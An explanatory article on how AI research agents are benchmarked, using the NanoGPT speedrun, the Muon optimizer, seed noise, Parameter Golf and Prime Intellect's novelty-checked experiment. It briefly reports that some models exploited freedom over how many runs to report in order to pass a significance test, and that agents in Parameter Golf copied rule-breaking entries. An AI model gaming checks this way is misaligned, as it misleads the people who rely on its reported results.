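# Novelty requirements in benchmarks for AI research agents

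## How research agents are tested, and the NanoGPT speedrun

A research agent is a language model that proposes changes to research code, runs experiments and decides what to try next with little or no human help. Most benchmarks (standard tests) for these agents are record tracks, which score an agent on how much it improves on the best known result, regardless of where the idea came from. A smaller group has a novelty requirement, so an entry counts only if a judge (a person, a program or another model) finds its central idea new. The same agent can do well on a record track and badly on a novelty track, even with the same task and hardware, because known methods leave a lot of room for adjustment.

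Interest in these tests grew with reports that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the non-benchmark evidence for those reports, including surveys of researchers and counts of merged code, and found it hard to turn into a measure of how much research had sped up. A benchmark at least keeps the task and the scoring method constant.

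### The research loop

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on a single GPU. According to his announcement, which Garry's List reposted, the human edits only a prompt and the agent edits only the training code. The agent makes a change, trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures the validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held out from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent saves the change and builds on it; otherwise it drops the change and tries another.

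Larger set-ups run the same cycle with more infrastructure. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes the version at Prime Intellect, an AI company that trains models and builds tools for them. The agent writes a variant of the training script, submits it to a shared cluster, reads the training log, and records the result in a file that it can consult after its working memory fills up. An agent's harness is the set of instructions, tools and files it works with.

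No step in the cycle depends on whether a change is novel. A new algorithm has to pass the same test as a change to a single number, and changing the number is much easier to try.

Benchmarks test different parts of the cycle:

- Engineering a better score. The agent gets a working program and a metric, and has to improve the metric, as in RE-Bench and MLE-bench.
- Reproducing a known result. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) has 19 tasks, each of which hands the agent the training script of an earlier record, with or without hints, and asks it to recover the improvement that came next.
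- Proposing ideas on paper. The agent writes a research proposal, experts or other models grade the text, and nobody runs the experiment.
- The full loop. The agent has to find an idea, implement it, test it and show that it works. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, 18 models made 153 attempts of this kind, the longest lasting more than a week.

Engineering tests and the full loop are similar, since both end in a numerical result. They differ mostly in how long the agent works and how much it has to decide for itself. For novelty, the difference between these tests and the paper tests matters more. Only a full loop with a novelty check requires an idea that is new and also works, because a proposal on paper can be new without being useful, and a useful engineering gain can come from an old idea.

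### The NanoGPT speedrun

The task later used for both kinds of track started as a hobbyist race. Karpathy had published code that reproduces the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. On eight H100 GPUs, the code took 45 minutes to reach a validation loss of 3.28. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into a competition to reach the same loss in less time, using the same text and the same eight GPUs.

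The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and the average covers the first 10,485,760 tokens of its validation set.

In early 2025, the rules of the original track required contestants to leave the stream of training and validation text unchanged, avoid certain slow compiler settings, and show that their result was not due to chance. Beyond that, Jordan wrote, "anything and everything is fair game". Contestants have changed the model's architecture, its numerical precision, the low-level GPU code, and how the work is divided among the eight chips. One record, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the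 underlying software library. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors as of March 2026, with the time at 1.43 minutes. In July, Bakouch reported 84 records and a time of 1.32 minutes.

The optimizer track is narrower. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights at each training step. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the model, its architecture and the data are all fixed on this track. Contestants may change the optimizer and its related settings: the starting values of the weights, the learning rate (the size of each step), its schedule over the run, and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). The score is the number of training steps taken to reach 3.28. Clock time doesn't count, so a method that learns more per step can win even if each step takes twice as long to compute.

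Bakouch considers the optimizer track closer to research because only a better method, not faster code, improves the result. The track is also convenient for agents because a training run takes 15 to 20 minutes, which allows 70 to 100 experiments a day even if the agent runs them one after another.

The reference entry needed 3,500 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of its agents' work on the track, reports that the best public record was 3,225 steps when the agents started in spring 2026. By August, someone had submitted a claim of 2,600 steps, which the maintainers had not yet accepted.

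### How Muon works

That reference entry uses an optimizer called Muon, and most submissions to the track are modifications of it. Jordan and several collaborators introduced Muon in the speedrun itself in October 2024, where it cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

At each training step, every weight matrix *W* has a gradient *G*, a matrix of the same shape pointing in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of *G* from *W*. Muon performs two operations on *G* before the subtraction.

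First, it averages gradients over time. At each step, it multiplies a momentum matrix *M* by a factor μ and adds the new gradient. With the usual μ of 0.95, a gradient from fourteen steps ago still counts about half as much as the current one, so noise from individual steps partly cancels out.

Muon then orthogonalises the momentum matrix, which makes its strength roughly equal in every direction. Any matrix can be written as *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of *M* along each direction. In practice, a few directions tend to dominate the momentum matrix and the rest are weak. Muon replaces *M* with something close to *UV*ᵀ, which has the same directions but with every strength set to 1. The usual explanation for why this helps is that the weak directions also contain something worth learning, though this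 is more a guess than an established result.

The last operation is the update. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the whole step is

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t \approx UV^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\, O_t .$$

Computing *UV*ᵀ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs nothing but matrix multiplication. It scales *M* down so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1, calls the result *X*, and then applies this formula five times:

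$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X, \qquad (a,b,c) = (3.4445,\,-4.7750,\,2.0315).$$

*Gram Newton-Schulz*, a 2026 article on speeding up this computation, explains why it works. The formula leaves *U* and *V* unchanged and turns each singular value σ into *a*σ + *b*σ³ + *c*σ⁵. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71. One of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them nearly disappears. The values keep fluctuating instead of settling at exactly 1 because Jordan chose coefficients that raise small values quickly. He found that the fluctuation did not harm training.

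Muon optimizes only the weight matrices inside the network. *Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin et al., 2024) uses AdamW, the older standard optimizer, for the input embeddings, the output layer and all vector parameters. On the optimizer track, a tuned AdamW without Muon needs 5,625 steps, while Muon needs 3,500. Outside the speedrun, developers have used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5.

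A variant can change any step of this sequence. NorMuon rescales the rows of the update after the Newton–Schulz iteration, so that no row gets a much bigger step than the others. MuonEq normalises before the iteration, and Contra-Muon alters the update after it. Polar Express keeps the iteration but replaces the fixed coefficients with a sequence that comes closer to *UV*ᵀ. Muon also has many settings that can be tuned without changing the algorithm. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation lists the learning rate, weight decay, momentum factor, the three coefficients, the number of iterations, a choice between two forms of momentum, and a correction for matrices that are far from square.

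### Seed noise and the statistical bar

Two training runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix random draws such as the starting weights. This seed noise is tolerable for people who run a handful of experiments, but an agent that tries several hundred variants and keeps the best will keep some that were merely lucky and then build on them.

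In July 2026, METR set agents to work on the original track from record 78 onwards. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress, but when METR re-ran their final code, it found no improvement over the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains.

Both tracks therefore require statistical evidence, and the original track requires enough runs to put the chance of a fluke below 1 in 100. Prime Intellect's August experiment, on the optimizer track, used a stricter test. The harness trains the recipe eight times, and a checking program accepts the record only if the eight losses average below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Averaging eight runs reduces the scatter by a factor of √8, so with a margin of 0.00141, a recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. (This implies that single runs of one recipe have a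 standard deviation of about 0.0013.) The test applies to each claim separately, so an agent that submitted a thousand such recipes should still expect about one to pass.

The number of runs and their seeds are fixed so that agents can't change them. Earlier, when agents could choose how many runs to report, some models exploited that choice to pass the test.

Step counts from experiments with different bars for passing can't be compared closely. The leaderboard lists the tuned Muon baseline at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule the same recipe passes only at 3,290. That 40-step difference is large on this track, where one late improvement that Prime Intellect singles out, by the model Claude Fable 5, saved 31 steps.

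Agents can also reduce the noise directly by comparing two recipes on the same seed. Rerunning a recipe on the same seed still changes the loss, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in exactly the same order, but the change is much smaller than with a new seed. Sharing a seed therefore reveals smaller differences between recipes for the same money. Prime Intellect deliberately left this technique out of the instructions, but the agent found it in 42 of roughly 100 runs.

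### Tuning, recombination and new mechanisms

A recipe that meets the threshold is better than the old one, but the reasons can be quite different, as examples from Muon show.

Tuning changes an algorithm's settings but not the algorithm itself. For example, the *Leaderboard* file of one workspace for agents has two entries for plain Muon. Muon needs 3,600 steps with a learning rate of 0.02 and weight decay of 0.01, and raising both settings by a quarter, to 0.025 and 0.0125, reduces that to 3,500.

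Recombination joins known methods without adding a new mechanism. In the first round of Prime Intellect's spring experiment, the agent Claude Code reached 3,100 steps by putting MuonEq before the Newton–Schulz iteration and Contra-Muon after it, then adding a momentum schedule and separate learning rates for different parts of the network. Others had already published both Muon variants, but finding that they work together, and at which settings, took hundreds of runs.

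A new mechanism changes what the optimizer computes in a way that nobody had used before. Muon is the standard example. METR sorted the speedrun's records by depth and origin, and gave Muon as its example of a breakthrough invented in the speedrun. It placed a change of one constant from 30 to 15 among the shallowest.

Even Muon builds on earlier work, though. The Newton–Schulz iteration is decades old, and Jordan credits Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with suggesting it earlier in 2024 as a way to compute part of Shampoo, an older optimizer. Jordan's group applied it after momentum, with coefficients and a low numerical precision that made it fast enough to use. That could arguably be called recombination. MuonEq is even harder to classify. Prime Intellect describes it and NorMuon as "nearly the same idea", except that one normalises before the iteration and the other after it. A record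 track doesn't require anyone to decide whether such methods are new, but Prime Intellect had to decide when it ruled out known methods and changes of settings for one wave of its spring experiment.

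## What a record score shows about research ability, and what it leaves out

A speedrun record is good evidence of some research skills, because whoever set it found a change that helps, got it working, and ran it often enough to rule out luck. But the score is only a time or a number of steps, so it doesn't show where the idea came from. Installing a library that makes training 5% faster earns the same credit as inventing a mechanism with the same effect.

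In the NanoGPT speedrun, outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Every record has a public code change with a description, and contributors often cite the paper or tweet behind the idea. METR relied on this history when it sorted the 77 records by depth and origin in April 2026.

### Where the speedrun's gains came from

METR's researcher went through the records with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave each idea one of three origins:

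- Imported: the contributor applied a technique directly from a paper or library, such as the Flash Attention 3 library.
- Adapted: the contributor changed existing work significantly. One record took the skip connections (shortcuts past some of the layers) of the U-net, an older network design, and built them into the language model.
- Invented: the core idea originated in the speedrun. Besides Muon, one example is Paired Head Attention, which has no clear precedent.

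Together, the records gave a 31-fold speedup. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to invented ones. The factors multiply because each record's speedup is the ratio of the old time to the new one. If *t*₀ is the starting time and *t*ₙ the time after the last record, then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_n} = \frac{t_0}{t_1}\cdot\frac{t_1}{t_2}\cdots\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_n}.$$

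When the ratios are multiplied, the intermediate times cancel and the order doesn't matter, so METR could group the ratios by origin. The product 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 is 32.2, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, imports account for about 55% of the progress, adaptations for about a third, and inventions for about a seventh.

Muon alone accounts for around half of the speedup that came from inventions. Its record was a speedup by a factor of 1.26, and all the other inventions combined contributed a factor of about 1.27.

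These figures depend on one researcher's labels, some of which are debatable. METR counts Bigram Hash Embedding as invented, though it combines a 2017 idea with ideas from Engram, a method from the AI company DeepSeek. Someone who considered Muon an adaptation of Shampoo would get a factor of about 3.8 for adapted ideas and 1.27 for invented ones. Imported ideas would still contribute the most even if every adaptation counted as an invention, since the two together would give a factor of 4.8, compared with 6.7 from imports.

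The share of inventions also rose over time. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, which mostly brought the code up to date with published research. After January 2025, a third of the records were inventions. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the time was below three minutes by May 2025, so the first 21 records gave a speedup of about 15x and all the later ones only about 2x. Invention therefore accounts for about a tenth of the early progress and a third of the later progress, and the roughly 19 later inventions gave an average speedup of a little over 1% each.

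METR's other label, depth, measures how non-obvious an idea is, on a scale of shallow, moderate, deep and breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas gave about 21x of the 31x, so deeper ideas contributed a factor of about 1.5. Record 12, for example, got a 30% speedup from FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention code. FlexAttention is sophisticated, but the contributor mostly just switched to it.

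### The records credited to AI agents

As of April 2026, the official history credited four records to an AI agent together with a human. All four agents were systems that specialist teams had built for research and optimization:

- Hiverge improved the way the training run divides work among GPUs, along with the gating of skip connections.
- Locus, from the company Intology, merged part of the loss calculation into a single GPU program.
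- Aster made the GPU code use memory more efficiently.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter sequences of text.

The gains were small. *Aster* (2026) reports 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster, which took eight iterations to get from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. But gains of that size were normal by then, including for human inventions.

METR rated all four of the agents' records as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It also warned against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than humans, because the four records look much like a random sample of recent human ones. A rough calculation supports the warning. If a third of recent human records are inventions, the chance that four picked at random include none is about 20% ((2/3)⁴). The chance falls below 5% only with eight or more records.

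The top of the depth scale is also hard for any recent record to reach, because METR defines a breakthrough as a research contribution that others have widely adopted. An idea from early 2026 had little time to be adopted by April.

The teams didn't disclose how much computation their agents used, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed first or how much the human partner steered the work. The record history includes only ideas that worked, a problem METR calls survivorship bias. An agent may also have seen the relevant idea in its training data, so a proposal that seems original could be a rediscovery.

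One of Station's contributions was discovering that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. This was useful research work, but it involved no new method, so it doesn't fit on a scale of novelty.

### Scoring agents against human progress

A benchmark can use the speedrun's history as a yardstick by starting an agent at an old record and measuring how much of the later human progress it recovers. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, did this in 2025 for one record at a time. Its measure is the fraction of speedup recovered:

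$$\mathrm{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}.$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of the record the agent starts from, *t*ᵢ₊₁ is the time of the next human record, and *t*′ᵢ₊₁ is the time the agent achieves. If the human record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it has recovered half of the speedup.

When agents got hints, they received pseudocode (an outline of the program), a text explanation, a short paper, or some combination. The team tested four models with five search procedures in 6,840 runs. Without hints, no combination of model and search procedure recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints, recovering about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three kinds.

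Even when the agents were given the idea, they recovered less than half of the gain. Many of their programs crashed, so most of the shortfall has nothing to do with originality. The agents also had trouble importing a known method. When the team added documentation for FlexAttention to the hints for record 12, o3-mini's average score fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

In another experiment, o3-mini had all the hints but had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. Scoring each step separately would have hidden this decline, because the agent would have started each new task from the human code instead of code containing its own earlier mistakes.

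The benchmark's creators say that it mainly tests reproduction, not innovation. The score doesn't show which one an agent did, because an agent working without hints could match the human time by a different route. To look for this, they compared the agents' code with the human solution. They used a model to convert each program into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the lists. Code closer to the human solution tended to be faster, but the correlation was modest.

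These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2025 or earlier. *NanoGPT-Bench*, which Intology published in May 2026, tested the newer coding agents Claude Code, Autoresearch and OpenAI's Codex. They recovered only 9.3% of human progress on the same problems.

Intology also found that the agents used most of their computation for tuning. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often in their reasoning, but still tended to avoid implementing them.

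That breakdown is more informative than the 9.3%, because a low score could come from an agent that tried many new algorithms and failed, or from one that hardly tried any. NanoGPT-Bench points to the second explanation, but it doesn't show how the agents would have done if they had been forced to try. A novelty requirement would test that. Intology has its own research agent, so it has some commercial interest in general coding agents looking weak. But Prime Intellect saw the same tendency in its spring experiment, where agents were good at trying many settings and combining methods.

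The 9.3% figure also doesn't indicate what agents can do at the end of 2026. In August, Prime Intellect's best closed-book run on the optimizer track (without access to the web, papers or other people's records) closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so an agent can evidently close most of the gap to a human record without one.

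### Four possible outcomes

An experiment's central idea is either new or known, and its result either beats the baseline or doesn't. The two kinds of track treat the combinations differently:

| Outcome | Record track | Novelty track |
|---|---|---|
| New idea, better result | Counts | Counts |
| Known idea, better result | Counts | Fails the novelty check |
| New idea, no better result | Doesn't count | Passes the novelty check but fails on performance |
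| Known idea, no better result | Doesn't count | Fails the novelty check |

A record track gives the first two outcomes the same credit. It also scores the last two the same, so an agent that tests fifty new mechanisms without success looks no different from one that spends its whole budget on poor settings for Muon. A novelty track can distinguish these agents if the organisers keep the failed entries. For example, Prime Intellect's novelty-checked wave never improved on its baseline, so a record track would have contained no results from it.

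Passing a novelty check shows little by itself. Anyone can change the Muon optimizer in a way that nobody has tried, perhaps by reversing the order of some rows halfway through the calculation. Most such changes will do nothing or make training worse, so a benchmark that checks for novelty still has to test performance.

The second row of the table shows the main drawback of a novelty track. Imported ideas drove most of the speedrun's progress, and a novelty rule would have excluded all of them. Taken at face value, METR's factor of 1.6 for invented ideas would have cut the time from 45 minutes to 28, rather than to 1.43. The real figure could be higher or lower, because many of the inventions improved a model that imports had already changed. A company that wants to train models faster would much prefer the imported ideas to the invented ones.

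Importing an existing method also takes skill. The agent has to know the literature, guess which method will help, and get it to work with everything already in the code. An agent that did this reliably would be valuable even if it never had an original idea, so a low score on a novelty track doesn't prove that an agent is a poor researcher.

A novelty rule probably excludes more progress on a new task than on an old one. When the speedrun began, contributors had not yet applied many published methods to Karpathy's code, and excluding those methods would have ruled out nearly all of the available progress. As contributors used them up, invention made up a larger share of the remaining progress. A novelty track therefore makes more sense on a mature benchmark, where the baseline already includes the obvious published methods.

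### Parameter Golf

One way to limit this drawback is to run both kinds of entry side by side. OpenAI did something similar in Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best small language model. The contest terms set a participation period from 18 March to 30 April 2026. The model's weights and training code were limited to a combined 16 MB, and training to ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Everyone used the same FineWeb training and validation data. Contestants also had to submit a short description of their approach.

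The score was in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better. The simple baseline OpenAI provided scored 1.22.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a review of the contest, describes two tracks. For the record track, OpenAI reproduced each leaderboard submission and checked that it had beaten the record that stood when it was submitted. For the nonrecord track, the judges cared less about the score and more about whether an approach was technically interesting.

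Entries on the record track included tuning, combinations of earlier work, borrowed techniques and new ideas. One entry that OpenAI praised combined the gains from two or three earlier submissions and then got a deeper model to work. Another was the first on the leaderboard to successfully use GPTQ-lite, a way to store a trained model's weights in fewer bits. OpenAI also highlighted several new modelling ideas, which it said came "from the literature or from scratch", a distinction that did not affect the ranking.

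The line between new and existing methods can be hard to draw. OpenAI credits one contest entry with adding new mechanisms from scratch, including BigramHash, which gives the model extra features based on pairs of adjacent tokens. But speedrun record 62, which predates the contest, also hashed pairs of tokens. The two methods may differ in detail, and OpenAI may only have meant that the contestant wrote the code from scratch. A novelty track would need a rule for such cases and a reference set (the earlier work that entries are compared against) that included the speedrun.

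In the nonrecord track, contestants tried dynamic tokenization, which varies how the model splits up text, and models that don't generate text one token after another. Half of the entries beat the 1.22 baseline, and the best scored 1.12. An ordinary leaderboard would have dropped the other half. OpenAI's three favourites weren't necessarily the three best performers.

Almost all entrants mentioned using coding agents, and the effects differed between the tracks. Many submissions were small changes to the top-scoring entries, which helped good ideas spread but also created a lot of noise. When an entry got an unusually good score by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied it and kept building on the same invalid approach. At the busiest times, OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day and relied on a Codex-based program to flag those that needed human review.

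In the nonrecord track, OpenAI thought agents had been especially helpful because they made it easy to prototype speculative ideas that contestants might otherwise have skipped. This suggests that what an agent works on depends a good deal on what people ask for. The agents' helpfulness isn't strong evidence of their originality, since contestants could choose the ideas and leave the agents to write the code.

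Parameter Golf also isn't a true novelty track, because judges can find an old idea technically interesting and OpenAI's review doesn't describe any systematic comparison with earlier work. But the contest does show that organisers can make room for unusual approaches and still keep the incentive to import good methods.

### What a fair comparison needs

The novelty requirement is only one possible reason an agent might do well on a record track and badly on a novelty track. The agent might also have had less time, a harder starting point or a stricter test on the novelty track.

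The two tracks should therefore share a baseline, meaning the same starting code, hardware and statistical threshold. Organisers still have to decide how advanced that baseline should be. METR points out that an agent starting from the latest record can't score by remembering the public records that led up to it, although it may still know useful ideas from papers. But contributors have spent months tuning the latest record's settings to its current methods, so a good new idea may look bad when it first replaces one of those methods. A plain baseline is easier to improve with old ideas as well as new ones.

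The budgets should be equal as well. *TrainBridge* (2026) has an example, though it compares two ways of guiding an agent instead of two tracks. TrainBridge is a system that speeds up training on NPUs, a type of AI chip, using evidence from how GPU software compiles the same program. Its developers tested it against a generic coding agent on speedrun record 50. Both started from the same NPU code, used the same Codex harness and had 12 hours for each of three runs. The generic agent's best training times averaged 419.2 seconds and TrainBridge's averaged 283.2, or 32.4% less. Three runs aren't many, but the set-up rules out a longer search or better starting code as the explanation.

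Equal budgets are harder to define between a record track and a novelty track. A known method often comes with published settings that work, while the agent has to find settings for a new one. Giving both tracks the same number of GPU hours is a fair way to compare how much an agent can achieve under each rule, but a less fair way to judge a new idea, which may need more tuning. Organisers could set aside a fixed tuning allowance for every idea that passes the novelty check. They should also count failed runs towards the budget and publish them, which would deal with the survivorship problem in the speedrun's history. Any comparison with people needs a budget too, since METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

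The last requirement is an ablation, in which the organisers remove the new part of an entry and measure how much of the gain disappears. Without an ablation, an agent could pass both tests by attaching a harmless new mechanism to a well-tuned recipe. Tuning alone can easily produce a gain, as it did for plain Muon on the optimizer track. TrainBridge's developers ran a similar check by testing the second of their system's two stages alone and then both stages together.

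For a novelty track, the organisers should remove the new mechanism and then retune the recipe with the same tuning allowance the full entry had. Otherwise the settings will still suit the removed mechanism, and its contribution will look too large. Suppose the baseline needs 3,500 steps and an entry with a new mechanism needs 3,400. If the entry without the mechanism needs 3,480 steps before retuning and 3,420 after, the mechanism saved 20 steps and better settings saved the other 80. The organisers would need to run each version several times, preferably on shared seeds, because seed noise could easily hide a 20-step difference.

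## The NanoGPT experiment that required new ideas

In May 2026, Prime Intellect published the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of tracks with and without a novelty requirement. Two agents, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, worked on the NanoGPT optimizer track under both conditions. In about two weeks, they made roughly 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours.

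Prime Intellect split the work into four waves and called the three without a novelty check v1, v2 and v3. In each cell with two numbers below, Claude Code's comes first:

| Wave | Starting point | Runs | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Muon baseline (3,500 steps) | 605 / 2,165 | 3,100 / 3,205 |
| Novelty | Muon baseline, new ideas only | 81 / 254 | No improvement |
| v2 | Results of v1 and ideas from the novelty wave | 459 / 2,729 | 3,040 / 3,037 |
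| v3 | Results of v2 and recent public submissions | 1,059 / 3,076 | 2,930 / 2,950 |

Both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps in v3, but neither improved on the baseline in the novelty wave. Bakouch, who launched the agents, had expected them to come up with some "crazy ideas" for optimizers, but they mostly combined ideas from published papers and made small improvements to existing methods.

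### From idea to training run

The novelty wave's rule was that every idea had to pass a novelty check before it counted. The agents did the checking themselves, and their write-ups in Prime Intellect's archive show the procedure:

1. The main agent started a subagent, a separate session of the same model with a narrower job, to derive an idea and write it up.
2. The subagent compared the idea with the others already on file. The first write-ups had nothing to compare against, but a later one went through 27 earlier ideas and listed the closest.
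3. An "existence check" looked for the idea in earlier work.
4. A rules check made sure that the idea changed only what the optimizer track allows.
5. The agent wrote a training script and ran it.

At least two write-ups also set a threshold for success in advance. The new method had to take at least 100 fewer steps than plain Muon, which the agent reported as taking 3,375 steps. The saving also had to hold on two seeds and be at least twice the seed noise.

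Some of the runs were controls. For example, when Claude Code tested a proposal that varied Muon's momentum factor during training, it launched plain Muon with a different fixed factor at the same time. This is good practice because a complicated rule for adjusting the momentum may help only by changing its average value.

### The proposals

Evo's *autoresearch-novelty-bench*, a scoring tool built on the archive, includes a table with the final validation loss of each run. The table counts runs slightly differently from the archive and lists 84 by Claude Code on 3 May, covering 38 written-up ideas. These four give a sense of the range:

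- Spectral momentum. Muon averages the gradients first and orthogonalises the average afterwards. This proposal kept the average itself orthogonal throughout training, using a few Newton–Schulz iterations to restore it after each update. Two versions ended at losses of 3.533 and 3.376, far worse than the target of 3.28.
- Anti-correlation Nesterov. Muon normally uses Nesterov momentum, which adds the current gradient to the momentum again just before orthogonalising. The proposal instead subtracted one component of the momentum, apparently the part that conflicts with the current gradient. A fixed version reached 3.2798 and 3.2771 on two seeds, and an adaptive version reached 3.2811.
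- Cross-block orthogonalisation. The model has 12 blocks, and Muon handles each block's matrices separately. The proposal also made the updates in different blocks perpendicular to each other, so that no two blocks would make the same change. It reached 3.2765 and 3.2780.
- Trust-region Muon. Trust-region methods are an old family of optimization methods that limit each step to a distance over which they can still predict the loss well. Claude Code's version for Muon reached 3.2724, the lowest loss of the day.

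Cross-block orthogonalisation also had a control with "shuffled" in its name, presumably the same operation with the blocks in scrambled order. The control reached 3.2777, between the real method's two results, so the proposed arrangement of blocks made no measurable difference.

Another proposal, a separate weight decay for each singular value, ended with a loss of 10.82584. The vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, according to *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026), and ln 50,304 is also 10.82584. This is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, so at the end of the run the model predicted tokens no better than uniform guessing.

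Complete failures like this were uncommon. More than half of the 84 runs reached the target, mostly with losses very close to plain Muon's. Many of the new mechanisms neither hurt nor improved the results.

### Why the label "improved" proves nothing

Evo's table labels 13 of the 84 runs "improved", 35 "neutral" and 36 "inconclusive". Two of the 13 improved runs are plain Muon with no changes, so an "improved" label is not enough to show that a new idea worked.

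The label seems to depend on a single cut-off. Every improved run first reached the target at step 3,375, and every neutral run at step 3,500, which suggests that the scripts measured validation loss only every 125 steps. A recipe therefore counts as improved if it reaches a loss of 3.28 one measurement before the reference figure of 3,500 steps, and plain Muon can do that too. A recipe near the cut-off can get either label depending on the seed. The fixed version of anti-correlation Nesterov was neutral on seed 1 and improved on seed 2, with the same script.

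One of the more promising proposals varied each layer's learning rate according to how noisy its gradients were. Claude Code ran it on three seeds, and all three runs have the label "improved". These are the losses next to the baseline's:

| Seed | Plain Muon | Noise-based learning rates | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27734 | 3.27732 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | Failed run | 3.27673 | – |
| 3 | 3.28023 | 3.27809 | 0.00214 |

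(The second baseline run ended at 3.32658. That is more than 30 standard deviations above the other two, so it probably crashed or stopped early.)

On seed 1, the new method and plain Muon are practically identical. The averages look better for the proposal, at 3.27738 for its three runs and 3.27879 for the two usable baseline runs, a difference of 0.00141. But the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.0013, so the standard error of that difference is

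$$0.0013 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.0012.$$

A method no better than Muon would do at least this well about one time in eight, and Claude Code tested dozens of methods. The third baseline run is also a little suspicious, because the table lists it as reaching 3.28 but its final loss is slightly higher than that. If that run was shorter than the others, the difference of 0.00141 is an overestimate.

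The proposal would pass the optimizer track's own significance test. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* gives the rule as

$$(3.28 - \bar{L})\sqrt{n} \ge 0.004,$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over *n* seeds. Here the left side is 0.00262 × √3, or 0.0045. But this only shows that the recipe reaches 3.28, not that it beats plain Muon, which can reach 3.28 in fewer steps. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports an average loss of 3.27866 for ten public runs of a tuned Muon baseline after 3,250 steps, and those runs pass the same test.

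Luck can explain most of the other good results. Besides the two baseline runs, 46 runs reached the target. If all of them were exactly as good as plain Muon, the lowest loss among them would still be expected to be about 0.003 below the average, at around 3.276. The lowest loss observed, apart from trust-region Muon's, was 3.2763.

Trust-region Muon is harder to dismiss. Its loss of 3.2724 is about four standard errors below the baseline's average, a large gap even for the best of 46. The gain might be real, or it might come from a longer run or a change in step size that an ordinary learning rate could match. The method first reached the target at the same measurement as plain Muon, and Claude Code did not repeat it on a second seed that day. Prime Intellect reports that the agents didn't get any of the wave's ideas to work, so either this result didn't hold up or nobody followed it up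 properly.

### Where the winning methods came from

The records from the other waves relied heavily on other people's work. Prime Intellect traced how the agents found three of the Muon variants they used in v1.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) credits NorMuon to a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues. Both agents learned of NorMuon early. A research subagent suggested it to Codex. Claude Code found it in the scripts of other speedrun tracks about 14.6 hours into the wave and put it on a list of tricks to try later.

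After NorMuon gave Claude Code a modest gain, another subagent found MuonEq among the public submissions. Codex first ran MuonEq about 74 hours after it first ran NorMuon, even though the two methods are very similar.

Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because the agent stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it. When it restarted, it downloaded the latest submissions, including Contra-Muon. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

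Nilin (2026), in *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon*, describes how the method works. Where Muon evens out the directions of the update, Contra-Muon makes the weak ones stronger than the strong ones, by subtracting some of the original momentum:

$$\text{update} = (1+c)\,O - c\,\frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert}.$$

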